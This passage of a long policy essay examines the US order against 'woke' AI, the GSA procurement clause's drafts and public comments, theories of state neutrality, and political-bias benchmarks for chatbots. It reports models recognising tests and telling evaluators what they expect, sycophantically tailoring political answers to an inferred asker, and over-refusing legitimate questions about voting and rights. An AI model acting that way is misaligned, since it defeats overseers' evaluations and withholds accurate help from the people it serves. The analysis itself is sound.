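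To test the objection, suppose a Democratic president reissues the order with "Christian nationalism" in place of DEI. The opening section defines the term to include ideas like fetal personhood, parental rights, American exceptionalism and the view that sex is fixed at birth, and the contract terms and penalties stay the same. Because "such as" introduces an example, both versions formally forbid every dogma, including the one the president likes.

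The swap changes which answers a vendor worries about. Say an official at the benefits office asks why approval rates differ by race. A good answer would list several possible explanations, including differences in income, paperwork errors and discrimination built into past policy. Under the real order, the last explanation comes close to "systemic racism", so a cautious vendor might train the model to omit it. Under the swapped order, the vendor could keep that explanation but might cut the argument from parental rights when a voter asks about childcare subsidies. Few people who welcome one version would call the other neutral, so the objection succeeds against the order's wording.

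Some of the order's complaints are valid. Changing the race of historical figures is inaccurate, and the truth-seeking principle would forbid it even if the order never mentioned DEI. A model that celebrates every race except one would violate any even-handed rule. Naming DEI mainly extends the prohibition to answers that use a disfavored concept and may well be true.

The same swap can't be made in the Energy Department's clause, because the clause names no doctrine to replace. That is good evidence that career procurement language can remove some partisanship from a political order. But the department still decides what counts as "systematic bias" and can define the tests, and its leaders answer to the president. Hegseth's memo also named DEI again only a month after the budget office left it out, so agencies can't treat the omission as settled policy.

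In *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order could reshape how US tech companies train*, law professor Mark Lemley proposed testing the order by whether the government would ban Grok, which he said xAI had deliberately engineered to give politically charged answers. If it would not, he argued, the order discriminates by viewpoint. So far the government has not used the order against Grok, but it has not used it against any model that conservatives consider woke either. The record therefore shows lax enforcement more clearly than biased enforcement. The Anthropic ruling is more worrying evidence about this administration as an author of AI norms, because the judge found that it had used its buying power to retaliate against a critic.

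The R Street Institute, which favors free markets and shares some of the administration's concerns about DEI, expects definitions of bias to change with each administration, with each party targeting different speech. That would weaken continuity, and a later president can also revoke an executive order.

*Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, a news report carried by WCCB Charlotte, compared the order with China's effort to make AI fit the ruling party's values. In both countries the executive names the ideology it wants models to promote or avoid. But the American order sets no passing score, bans no topics and does not formally apply to consumer chatbots. US courts can also overrule the president.

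Minorities have less protection than that comparison might suggest. Jain suspected that officials would label any information about transgender care "woke". The order creates no enforceable right, so a transgender applicant who got an evasive answer from a federal AI assistant could not sue under it. The Energy Department's version offers a little more protection, since it requires tests for demographic bias and, before a purchase, an assessment of civil rights effects.

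### What disclosure can do

Defenders of the policy can reply that the order's wording matters less than how the memo applies it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, points out that the memo prohibits no particular model. Vendors explain how they built and tested a model, and the agency decides whether to buy it. The order directed the budget office to avoid over-prescription and allow different approaches. On this reading, the president has mostly required developers to reveal norms they had already written, which is useful whatever one thinks of DEI.

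Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, thinks the disclosures are too weak for that purpose. Vendors run their own bias tests and report the scores, often on benchmarks that the AI industry developed and that companies can train their models to pass. An earlier budget office memo on buying AI required independent evaluation, which M-26-04 does not mention. M-26-04 also does not specify how detailed a model card must be. Hickok notes that the card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

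She also objects that user complaints usually go to the vendor, which decides whether to change anything. The memo partly addresses this by requiring agencies to let their staff report violations, but it sets no rules for handling the reports and gives the public no access to them. Her criticism of how the memo treats existing contracts is harder to answer. Agencies need only amend those contracts "to the extent practicable", or before they exercise an option to extend, and most of the big developers had signed theirs before the memo came out.

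Her criticism is in some tension with the capture objection. While vendors grade themselves, officials have little chance to impose their politics through the tests, but the norm has little force. If officials did the grading, the norm would have force, but officials could write tests that detect only one kind of bias. Hickok's preferred remedy, independent evaluation with public results, would reduce both problems, provided the president did not choose the evaluators.

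### The First Amendment

The First Amendment forbids the government to suppress speech because of its viewpoint, but gives it much more freedom over what it buys. As MLex puts it, the government may send a message through its spending. An agency can ask for an assistant that does not volunteer opinions on affirmative action, just as it can ask for a training manual that leaves them out. Rozenshtein considers the order likely constitutional for this reason, and even the judge who ruled for Anthropic said the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor.

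A contract condition raises a legal problem when it controls what a company says outside the contract. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups with federal AIDS funding to adopt a policy against prostitution, because it controlled what they said beyond the funded program. One phrase in the AI order comes close to doing the same, the requirement that models be "developed in accordance with" the principles. A developer typically sells everyone the same model, so training changes made to keep a federal contract also change what the public hears. Government Executive (2025) expected the government's buying power to affect the whole industry, and the Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) predicted censorship and poorer access to information online.

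Agencies could avoid most of this by asking for neutrality only in the federal version, through standing instructions and filters that the developer adds for government customers. The memo lists customizable instructions among the controls an agency may ask about, so this method is available. Punishing a company for its public statements is a much clearer violation. The judge in the Anthropic case found unlawful retaliation because the administration had gone far beyond choosing another supplier.

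## Whether a government's AI can be neutral between citizens' values

The US order and the Energy Department's contract clause both require neutral models, though the clause is worded more even-handedly. A vendor who wants to comply still has to know what a neutral answer looks like. Political philosophers have argued for half a century over a closely related doctrine, state neutrality, which holds that a state should not favor one citizen's idea of the good life over another's. Ronald Dworkin, quoted in *Justice and human good*, wanted government policies to "be neutral on the question of the good life".

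Charles Larmore defended state neutrality as a matter of respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he thought persons are distinctive because they can think and act on reasons. A state that respects a citizen must therefore be able to justify its principles to her as well as it can to people who already agree with them. Since reasonable people disagree in good faith about how to live, officials should set aside views on that question and argue from common ground.

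John Rawls called reasoning from such common ground public reason. Roughly, officials who decide fundamental political matters should give reasons that other reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he applied this ideal to judges, legislators, chief executives and candidates for office, but not to media of any kind or the "background culture" of private associations. By this division, a developer's consumer chatbot would probably be exempt, but the benefits office's assistant, built on the same model, would not be, because it would be acting for officials. So a government has a reason to set stricter norms for its own AI than the vendor sets for everyone else.

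Joseph Raz replied that a liberal state may promote good lives, a position called perfectionism. He believed that many incompatible ways of life are good, that some are worthless, and that strict neutrality would endanger cherished parts of a culture. He answered the argument from respect by pointing out that people can revise their views. A government arguably shows more respect for a citizen's ability to reason when it gives her honest reasons for thinking she is mistaken than when it keeps quiet.

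Raz's position is somewhat persuasive when applied to an AI assistant. Hardly anyone would mind if the benefits office's assistant encouraged a parent to read to her child. But it depends on officials reliably judging which ways of life are good, and an applicant who dislikes their ideals can't take her claim to a different benefits office.

### Justification, effect and treatment

Suppose the office pays a childcare subsidy to working parents and a smaller allowance to parents who stay home with a young child. The mother of a one-year-old could qualify for either, and she asks the assistant whether she should go back to work. Alan Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2011) distinguishes three things neutrality could require here.

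Neutrality of justification bars the office from choosing an answer because it judges one way of life better than the other. Neutrality of effect bars the office from choosing an answer that makes either way of life more successful, relative to some baseline, unless the office offsets the change. Neutrality of treatment, Patten's own proposal, requires the office to accommodate both equally, whatever the results.

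| The assistant's answer | Justification | Effect | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends work, because employment reduces child poverty and the benefits bill | Neutral | Not neutral | Not neutral |
| Explains both choices in equal detail and recommends neither, after which more mothers choose work | Neutral | Not neutral | Neutral |
| Gives home care extra emphasis, so that the overall numbers stay the same | Neutral, if the office does not think home care better | Neutral | Not neutral |

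Neutrality of justification permits all three answers, neutrality of effect only the last, and neutrality of treatment only the middle one.

Patten considers the permissiveness a defect. A state could establish the majority's church purely to increase its own authority, with no opinion on whether the religion was true, and few people would call that neutral. Neutrality of effect is too strict, because nearly every policy fails it. Even basic liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to keep their followers. Neutrality of effect would also be a bad norm for an assistant, since the office would have to play down a fact about the subsidy whenever too many mothers acted on it.

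Neutrality of treatment therefore suits an assistant best, though it can leave small groups with little. Patten imagines a public field that any team may book. The softball players benefit, but the town's few cricketers, who have the same right to the field, never find enough people for a match. Similarly, equally detailed information about nurseries and home care is of little use to a mother whose community raises its children collectively. The office could also explain, in comparable detail, how the rules apply to shared care, an approach Patten calls evenhandedness.

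Patten treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other reasons can override. He also denies that the state owes it to people whose idea of the good life would take away others' freedom to live by their own. On this view, the assistant need not be even-handed with a husband who asks how to use the rules to stop his wife from working.

### Questions that have an answer

The mother will probably also ask whether she keeps her payment if she works two days a week, which is a legal question that the assistant can answer from the regulations. Whether children who start nursery at one learn to talk earlier is a factual question, even if the evidence is mixed and the assistant should say so. Whether a good mother stays at home is a question of value. She loses little if the assistant declines the value question, because she can ask her friends, but she may lose the subsidy if it declines the legal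 one. A filter that blocks political topics could easily make it decline the legal question, because family policy is political.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, warn that refusals to answer can keep members of a minority from learning their rights. They also tested how models handle questions that, in their view, need no balancing. GPT-4o gave straightforward answers to 88.6% of 44 voting questions from official US websites, and to 64.6% of 48 questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided 16.7% of the rights questions and gave a range of viewpoints on another 68.8%. The rights questions asked for opinions, so giving a range of viewpoints was not always a mistake. But if an applicant asks whether she can appeal a decision, a model with the same habit might tell her that people disagree about appeals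 instead of telling her that she can and by what date.

An assistant that answers can get the facts wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That is a good reason to give the assistant the current regulations and have it pass hard cases to a caseworker, but not to have it refuse to answer, since the applicant has to act either way.

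The voter's question about whether the benefits policy is fair mixes facts with values. The assistant can report who receives what and how often the office wrongly rejects a claim, and explain why people weigh those facts differently. The factual part can still be slanted. As Stray points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), an answer can mislead even if every statement in it is true, by leaving things out or choosing convenient examples.

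### When the state speaks for itself

American constitutional law requires much less neutrality from the state. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court sided without dissent with a Utah city that had a donated Ten Commandments monument in a public park but refused Summum, a small religious group, when it offered a monument of its own Seven Aphorisms. The city said it took only monuments that related to local history or came from groups with long ties to the town. The Court held that permanent monuments in a public park are government speech, even when privately donated, and that the First Amendment's free speech clause does not restrict what a government says for itself. Other rules still apply, such as the ban on establishing a religion, and voters can remove officials whose message they dislike.

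The city's stated reason involved no judgment about either religion, so its refusal arguably met neutrality of justification. It failed neutrality of treatment, because the city gave one faith a place in the park and refused another.

By the same reasoning, the free speech clause would let a benefits office have its assistant defend the benefits policy, provided the assistant's words count as the state's own speech. That is harder to establish for an assistant than for a monument. In *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022), the Court considered whether flags that private groups raised outside city hall were government speech. It looked at the history of the practice, who the public would think was speaking, and how much the city had controlled the message. Boston lost, mainly because it had approved hundreds of flag-raisings without reviewing what the flags expressed.

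On those criteria, the state is speaking when its assistant explains the household-income rule, because offices have always explained their rules, applicants treat the answer as official, and the office controls the content. If the assistant helps the same applicant write an angry letter to her representative, it is more like a computer in a public library. The words are hers, and a state that offered this help only to people who praised its policies would be discriminating by viewpoint.

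The voter's question about fairness falls between these cases. He would probably assume the answer is the government's, but it may come from developer defaults that nobody at the office has read. In that respect the office resembles Boston, and it could strengthen its claim that the answer is its own speech by writing the norm itself.

Voters are also a weaker check on an assistant than on a public monument, because an assistant answers in private and may tell different people different things. A sensible norm would have the assistant give the government's reasons, labeled as the government's, along with the main objections. US free speech law does not require this when a state speaks for itself, but a legislature or agency could.

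### What the tests count as neutral

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models more than two dozen political questions. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written the questions, which covered subjects such as the death penalty and taxes on the wealthy (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter then sorted the answers by whether they contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both, so a neutral answer was one with arguments from both sides.

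Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead scores a model on whether it gives equally thorough, well-supported help to users on opposite political sides. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing positions, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. The table shows these scores beside the Post's results, as given in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

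| Model family | Post, June 2026: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Anthropic, November 2025: even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 89% (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek | 70% (V4 Pro) | Not tested |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | Not tested |
| Claude | 43% (Opus 4.8) | 95% (Opus 4.1), 94% (Sonnet 4.5) |
| Grok | 40% (4.3) | 96% (Grok 4) |
| Gemini | 7% (3.1 Pro) | 97% (2.5 Pro) |
| Llama | Not tested | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) |

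The versions differ, but the standards probably explain more of the gap. A model can write equally good essays for both sides and still give a one-sided answer when somebody asks what should happen. The Post's word limit also leaves little room for more than one argument. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context, and OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. But Gemini usually fitted both sides into 30 words, so the limit is only part of the explanation.

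In presenting both sides, Gemini offered an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for its resources, which no other model did. A test that credits both sides on every question rewards that answer. The Decoder similarly objects that some positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. Frazier and Reddie say that purchasing officials also have no rule for how much slant should disqualify a model.

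OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded five ways, from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good cause. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107 for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, and reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions drew more biased answers than angry conservative ones.

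OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias. This is compatible with the Post's 80%, because most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. A benefits office should care more about how its AI answers when an applicant asks a political question.

Each company picked the definition, wrote the questions and used its own model as the main grader. OpenAI took its baseline from its own model specification and wrote reference answers to illustrate it. Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions, and two competitors outscored Claude, which is some evidence against favoritism. GPT-5, used as a second grader, agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies when one was polite but vague and didn't do what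 the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven.

Other researchers take their baseline from outside the companies. Andrew Hall and colleagues at Stanford and Dartmouth, whose questions the Post borrowed, asked a national sample of 10,000 Americans which answers seemed slanted. Schaul reports that people preferred neutral answers even to those that favored their own party. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, a small change to the instructions made many models seem more neutral to users, so an agency can correct some of the slant without retraining a model. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models with the votes of elected members, which gives the baseline a democratic source but means an election could change it.

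None of these tests measures effects on users, but Stray cites an experiment from early 2024 that did. Conversations with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. He does not consider this proof of bias, since a model that could never change anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments. No test of answers can measure neutrality of justification, because it depends on why somebody chose the norm. Outsiders can judge that only if the author publishes its reasons.

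A model's slant also depends on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When the asker gave no identity, the models guessed 75% of the time that the asker wanted the Democratic answer. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual audits partly measure how much a model adjusts its answers to suit the presumed auditor.

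A benefits assistant may know enough about an applicant's age, address and family circumstances to guess her politics. Two mothers with identical claims could then get different advice about going back to work. Language might matter too. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages and found that their measured politics shifted with the language, the phrasing and the answer format. An office would have to test its own assistant in the languages its applicants use, with realistic case files.

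### Whether neutrality can be approximated

Fisher and colleagues conclude that full political neutrality is impossible. They argue that every answer takes some position, because a moderate view is still a political view and silence favors whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, since consequences are uncertain and intentions are hard to see. Developers also train models on slanted text, using raters who have political opinions.

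The point about tolerance applies only if neutrality is supposed to rest on no values, and Patten doesn't claim that it does. He bases neutrality on the liberal value that people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions, just as a country may stay neutral in a dispute to preserve a friendship. Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who hold such values. Their point about silence is much stronger, because if the assistant never mentions the home-care allowance, people will choose the better-known subsidy by default.

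"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" recommends approximating neutrality and describes eight methods. For a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering the question, present all reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and label the bias. Across many conversations, a system can treat all users the same way, mirror each user's politics, or publish its own leanings. The eighth method is to offer many systems with different biases, so people can choose among or compare them.

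The word "approximation" is slightly misleading because the methods do not all lead toward one ideal. A system cannot both answer everyone alike and mirror each user. A public office should clearly answer everyone alike, since an applicant's politics should not affect the advice she gets. A benefits office also cannot rely on a variety of biased systems if its applicants have only one assistant. The other methods are usable, and the best one depends on the question. For example, the assistant should give the main viewpoints to the voter who asks about fairness, but refuse to help someone threaten a caseworker.

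Their own trial of the scheme offers limited support. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21%. But the researchers decided which method was right for each type of question, and GPT-4o, which scored best, also labeled the answers. On the fixed questionnaires that Törnberg and Schimmel used, GPT-4o leaned clearly left. A model that looks balanced when it has room to explain can apparently still look partisan when it must pick an option. Balanced essays are therefore weak evidence that a model will be neutral when an office uses it to sort or score applications.

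Stray proposes a more exact target, "maximum equal approval". Researchers would survey people on each side of a dispute and ask whether an answer fairly includes their view, among others. The best answer is the one with the highest approval rate among those that all sides approve equally. Small groups count as much as large ones, which should help minorities, and developers could train models on the results. On a question as bitterly disputed as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, Stray thinks the best answer might win only 20% approval from each side, which would still be useful to know. But somebody must first list the sides, and Stray would leave out insignificant views, roughly those that few people hold or on which little depends.

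Neutrality of treatment rules out some norms for a government's AI, whoever writes them. A president, legislature or developer may not have the assistant tell mothers that good parents stay at home or that independent women work, even by default. But neutrality does not determine which of them should write the norms, and a statute that only requires neutrality leaves most of their content open. Somebody must still decide whether the effect of nurseries on children is a settled fact or a disputed one, whether collective child-rearing counts as a significant view, and whether equal treatment means identical answers or comparable ones. Whoever decides these questions is writing the norm, and could favor the governing party by leaving its critics off the list of significant views.

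## The federal purchasing clause: public comment as a way to write norms

Before an agency settles questions like these, it can publish a draft and invite public comment. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, did this with clause 552.239-7001, its contract clause for language models. The clause carries out the president's order on ideological neutrality. GSA changed the wording twice in seven months, and enough of the drafts and comments are public to trace roughly what the commenters achieved.

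The full procedure, notice-and-comment rulemaking, comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cites its legal authority. Anyone may send written comments, which usually go into a public online file called a docket. The agency then revises, drops or keeps the proposal. If it goes ahead, it publishes a final rule with its reasons and its answers to the significant comments, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can set the rule aside if the agency ignored an important objection or had no rational explanation.

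The 1946 act exempts rules about contracts from its public comment requirement, but a separate purchasing statute covers most of what that exemption leaves out. A purchasing rule with a significant effect on contractors generally needs at least 30 days of public comment and can't take effect until 60 days after publication. An agency may waive these requirements in urgent circumstances, but the rule is then temporary and the agency must still take comments.

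Agencies can also depart from the purchasing rules through a "deviation", which may cover one contract or a whole class of them. Deviations became a routine way to change the rules when the Trump administration began rewriting the federal purchasing code. The Department of Commerce (2025) describes May 2025 guidance that agencies should issue their own class deviations within 30 days of receiving new text. At GSA, Koses (2026) set the same order in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, with deviations first and "full notice and comment" later. According to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026), the council in charge of the wider rewrite published several of its formal proposals on June 23, 2026, more than a year after the May 2025 guidance.

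### Three versions of the clause

GSA published its first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6 with an advance notice of changes to its Schedule contracts, the standing agreements from which agencies buy. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) pointed out that this was not traditional notice-and-comment rulemaking. Companies had two weeks to respond, and the day before the deadline GSA gave them two more weeks, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

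The March draft gave the government a license to use a model for "any lawful Government purpose" (the Pentagon made a similar demand of Anthropic). It also barred refusals based on the vendor's "discretionary policies". Suppose a benefits office asks the model to list likely fraudsters, but the vendor's usage policy prohibits profiling individuals. A filter that enforced the policy would have breached the contract. But the draft did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, so it apparently allowed refusals that came from training. The vendor and the agency could agree to change the refusal rule for a particular order, but not the neutrality duty.

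GSA published a redraft on June 17, this time in the Federal Register, and took comments until August 3. But GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) left open whether a deviation, a formal rulemaking or both would follow. The redraft removed the ban on refusals and stopped naming DEI. The lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, noticed that it also made the neutrality duty stricter by requiring vendors to ensure neutrality, rather than only make "commercial efforts" to ensure it.

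That change drew criticism at a listening session at George Washington University on July 14. According to Alston & Bird (2026), the complaints were that the principles had no objective benchmarks, that the government could test models against undisclosed ones, and that a vague duty of neutrality threatened free expression. Someone also warned that a model may recognize a test and give the evaluators the answers they expect. Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, seems to have taken the criticism in good humor. "We just totally nailed the unbiased AI principles," he joked, according to Washington Technology's *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (2026).

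On September 28, GSA issued the clause as a class deviation. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it in new contracts from October 19. According to Will, they have discretion for existing contracts.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality and truth | Vendor makes "commercial efforts" to ensure a truthful, "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that does not favor "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | Vendor must "ensure" this, with no dogma named; no partisan judgments added through training data, fine-tuning or standing instructions | Vendor makes "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity"; the list of neutrality principles is gone |
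| Refusals | Model "must not refuse" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies" | No such ban; license limited to the contract's purposes | No reported return of the ban |
| Government tests | For bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses; benchmarks secret | Benchmarks secret unless the government cites bias to justify action against the vendor | Same list of subjects as in March |
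| Penalties | Suspension until the vendor fixes the problem; vendor pays reasonable removal costs | Same, but the contracting officer sets a cap on the costs | Suspension "at any time"; costs capped at 25% of the affected order |

The refusal rule and the neutrality duty overlap more than the table shows. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to check how their models handle politically sensitive questions, because a vendor's content policy could put contractors in breach of the neutrality duty even after the refusal rule was dropped. If the benefits assistant declined every question about racial gaps in approval rates, an official could call that a partisan judgment. The September wording reduces this risk because it requires vendors to make only reasonable efforts.

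All three versions override a vendor's own terms where the two conflict. The September version overrides even conflicting terms that a user accepts by clicking a button, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, another Wiley alert. But without the March license, the clause contains much less that could conflict with a usage policy against profiling.

### Who commented and which words changed

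Three weeks into the second round, GSA had received six comments, according to Federal News Network's *GSA praised for initial changes to AI draft regs* (2026), and by mid-July it had 16. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, counts more than 75 by the deadline, so roughly four in five arrived in the last three weeks.

That total counts companies and individuals together. The vendors included Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft. The trade groups included BSA, which represents the software industry, and the Professional Services Council, which represents contractors and issued the *PSC Statement on GSA AI Clause Comments* (2026). Another trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell to the government, sent a long, line-by-line critique, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).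 Among civil-liberties organizations, the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed jointly with the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Upturn. A simple count would be misleading anyway, because one comment can represent many organizations. Nvidia's comment, for example, cited a letter defending open-weight models that it had signed with more than 230 other companies.

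Individuals are harder to find in the published accounts. The clearest case is Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who spoke at the listening session. She proposed three questions for deciding which records of the government's AI use deserve protection, according to FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA's proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say* (2026). A definition in the September clause uses nearly the same criteria.

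Some other requests can be traced to the text. Several parties, including the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), opposed the March refusal ban and "any lawful use" license.

| Request | Who made it | What GSA did |
|---|---|---|
| Drop "any lawful use" | ARI, BSA and civil-liberties groups | Dropped it in June |
| Require only "commercially reasonable efforts" at truthfulness | Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement | Adopted "reasonable efforts" in September |
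| Remove the neutrality principles, or replace them with testable criteria | EPIC and partners wanted removal; the procurement coalition wanted criteria | Cut the list, but kept the tests |
| Set a standard cap on removal costs | The procurement coalition | Set one at 25% of the affected order |
| Narrow the duty to report every breach within 72 hours | The procurement coalition | Limited it to material violations |
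| Attach duties to whoever handles government data | Nvidia | Did so for subcontractors |
| Withdraw the whole clause | Palantir | Kept it |

Similar wording doesn't prove that a comment caused a change, particularly when several groups wanted the same thing. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, also credits industry requests for some of the new language, and a GSA spokesperson said the revised clause reflected the agency's engagement with commenters. But GSA may have removed "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" in June simply to match a December 2025 memo from the president's budget office, which had already left DEI out.

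The stricter neutrality duty in June is harder to explain. Vendors had no reason to want it, and the civil-liberties groups thought the principles were too vague to enforce. Tillipman told Federal News Network that one could see a tension in the draft between the administration's priorities and what career staff seemed to be working on. If she is right, the public comments were one influence on a text that officials were already arguing about.

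Commenters had more success in reducing vendors' duties than in limiting the government's powers. GSA softened the neutrality duty and capped the costs, but it kept its right to test for almost anything. It also widened its right to suspend a model, which in June had applied only until the vendor fixed the problem.

### "Unsolicited ideological content"

The main surviving complaint about neutrality concerns the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" in the list of things the government may test for, which was in the March draft and remains in the September clause. In *'Hallelujah'*, Will (2026) quotes EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, who supports testing models for bias but does not know what the phrase means. She worries that officials could apply it to content they dislike and then refuse to work with the vendor.

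The words have a sensible reading. If an applicant asks when her payment will arrive, the office should not want the assistant to add an unrequested paragraph criticizing capitalism. Most people would agree, whatever the assistant's politics. It is less clear how a tester would mark an answer that mentions past discrimination when an official has asked about racial gaps in approval rates. That depends on the benchmark, and the March draft did not require the government to show anyone its benchmarks.

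The September text no longer forbids a vendor to build in ideological judgments. It only makes them a subject for tests, so a model that fails has not necessarily broken the contract. But the government can suspend the model at any time, and a vendor that fears suspension will train its model to pass the tests. Publishing the benchmarks would let vendors and the public see what counts as ideological, though it would also make the tests easier to game. GSA could publish the criteria and sample questions while keeping the live questions secret.

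Vendors must still document, on request, how they test for compliance with the "unbiased AI principles", even though GSA cut the list of those principles. A contracting officer looking for them would presumably turn to the president's order, which does name DEI. Tillipman greeted the cut with "Hallelujah" but noted that GSA can only do so much while the order stands. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thinks the pared-back version leaves less opportunity for political misuse, although an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

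In this respect the American process resembles China's consultation on its national AI standard, where the public could comment on the tests but not on which content was forbidden. American commenters had more influence, because GSA removed some of the contested content from its clause. But the order still stands, and comments to GSA cannot repeal it.

### Reasons, records and courts

If GSA completes a formal rulemaking, it will have to explain why it kept these tests over the objections of both EPIC and the vendors, and a court could review the explanation. This would add a lot of throughput legitimacy. So far, the deviation has a public docket but no comparable explanation. GSA does not expect to post a line-by-line account of its changes. In January, Koses suggested that people use AI tools to compare the old and new versions of GSA's purchasing rules.

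GSA consulted more than it had to at this stage. It extended the first deadline, published a second draft and held a public session, and it promises another comment period before the clause becomes a regulation. An industry executive told Federal News Network that GSA had changed the process as well as the rule. But comments are most useful before a text takes effect. By the time the formal round opens, vendors will have signed contracts and adjusted their models, and officials will be reluctant to reopen a clause already in use.

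Courts can review clauses that agencies add by deviation. In December 2021 a federal judge in Georgia blocked a Covid-19 vaccine requirement that agencies had added to contracts this way, finding that the president had probably exceeded his authority over purchasing. Palantir raised a similar issue in its comment, arguing that GSA has no independent authority to issue a governmentwide rule. But few vendors like to sue a customer as large as the federal government, and an applicant who gets a slanted answer would have difficulty getting any court to hear her because she isn't a party to the contract.

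### Organized commenters

Anyone can submit a public comment, but doing so takes time, money and some knowledge of purchasing law. The political scientists Jason and Susan Webb Yackee studied about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that agencies appeared to change final rules to suit business commenters but not other interest groups.

GSA's clause is a poor test of that finding, because the companies and the civil-liberties groups mostly wanted the same changes on refusals and neutrality. The companies' main reason was that they could not guarantee compliance. EPIC and its partners also feared that an administration would pressure developers to suit its politics. If the two sides had disagreed, the companies would have had more leverage, because they can threaten to reject GSA's terms, while benefits applicants have no comparable threat. Palantir's Menaka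 Kalaskar warned at the listening session that if the big developers rejected the terms, agencies would have to buy the most advanced models elsewhere.

GSA's questions did little to bring in the applicants' point of view. They covered the clause's scope, data ownership and accountability, the roles of different suppliers, their subcontracts and foreign control, but not how a model should treat the people it serves. The procurement coalition had to raise its objections to the neutrality principles under the heading of contractor accountability. Civil rights groups did argue for the public in the first round, in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), but an advocate's letter is a poor substitute for hearing from someone an AI has wrongly put on a fraud list.

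The vendors' strong presence had benefits too. The procurement coalition pointed out that no available model can guarantee truthful answers, which meant the June draft made vendors liable for errors that nobody knows how to eliminate. A norm that no vendor can satisfy lets officials choose whom to punish, and an author that hadn't heard from the industry could easily have missed this problem.

### Machine-written comments and slow rules

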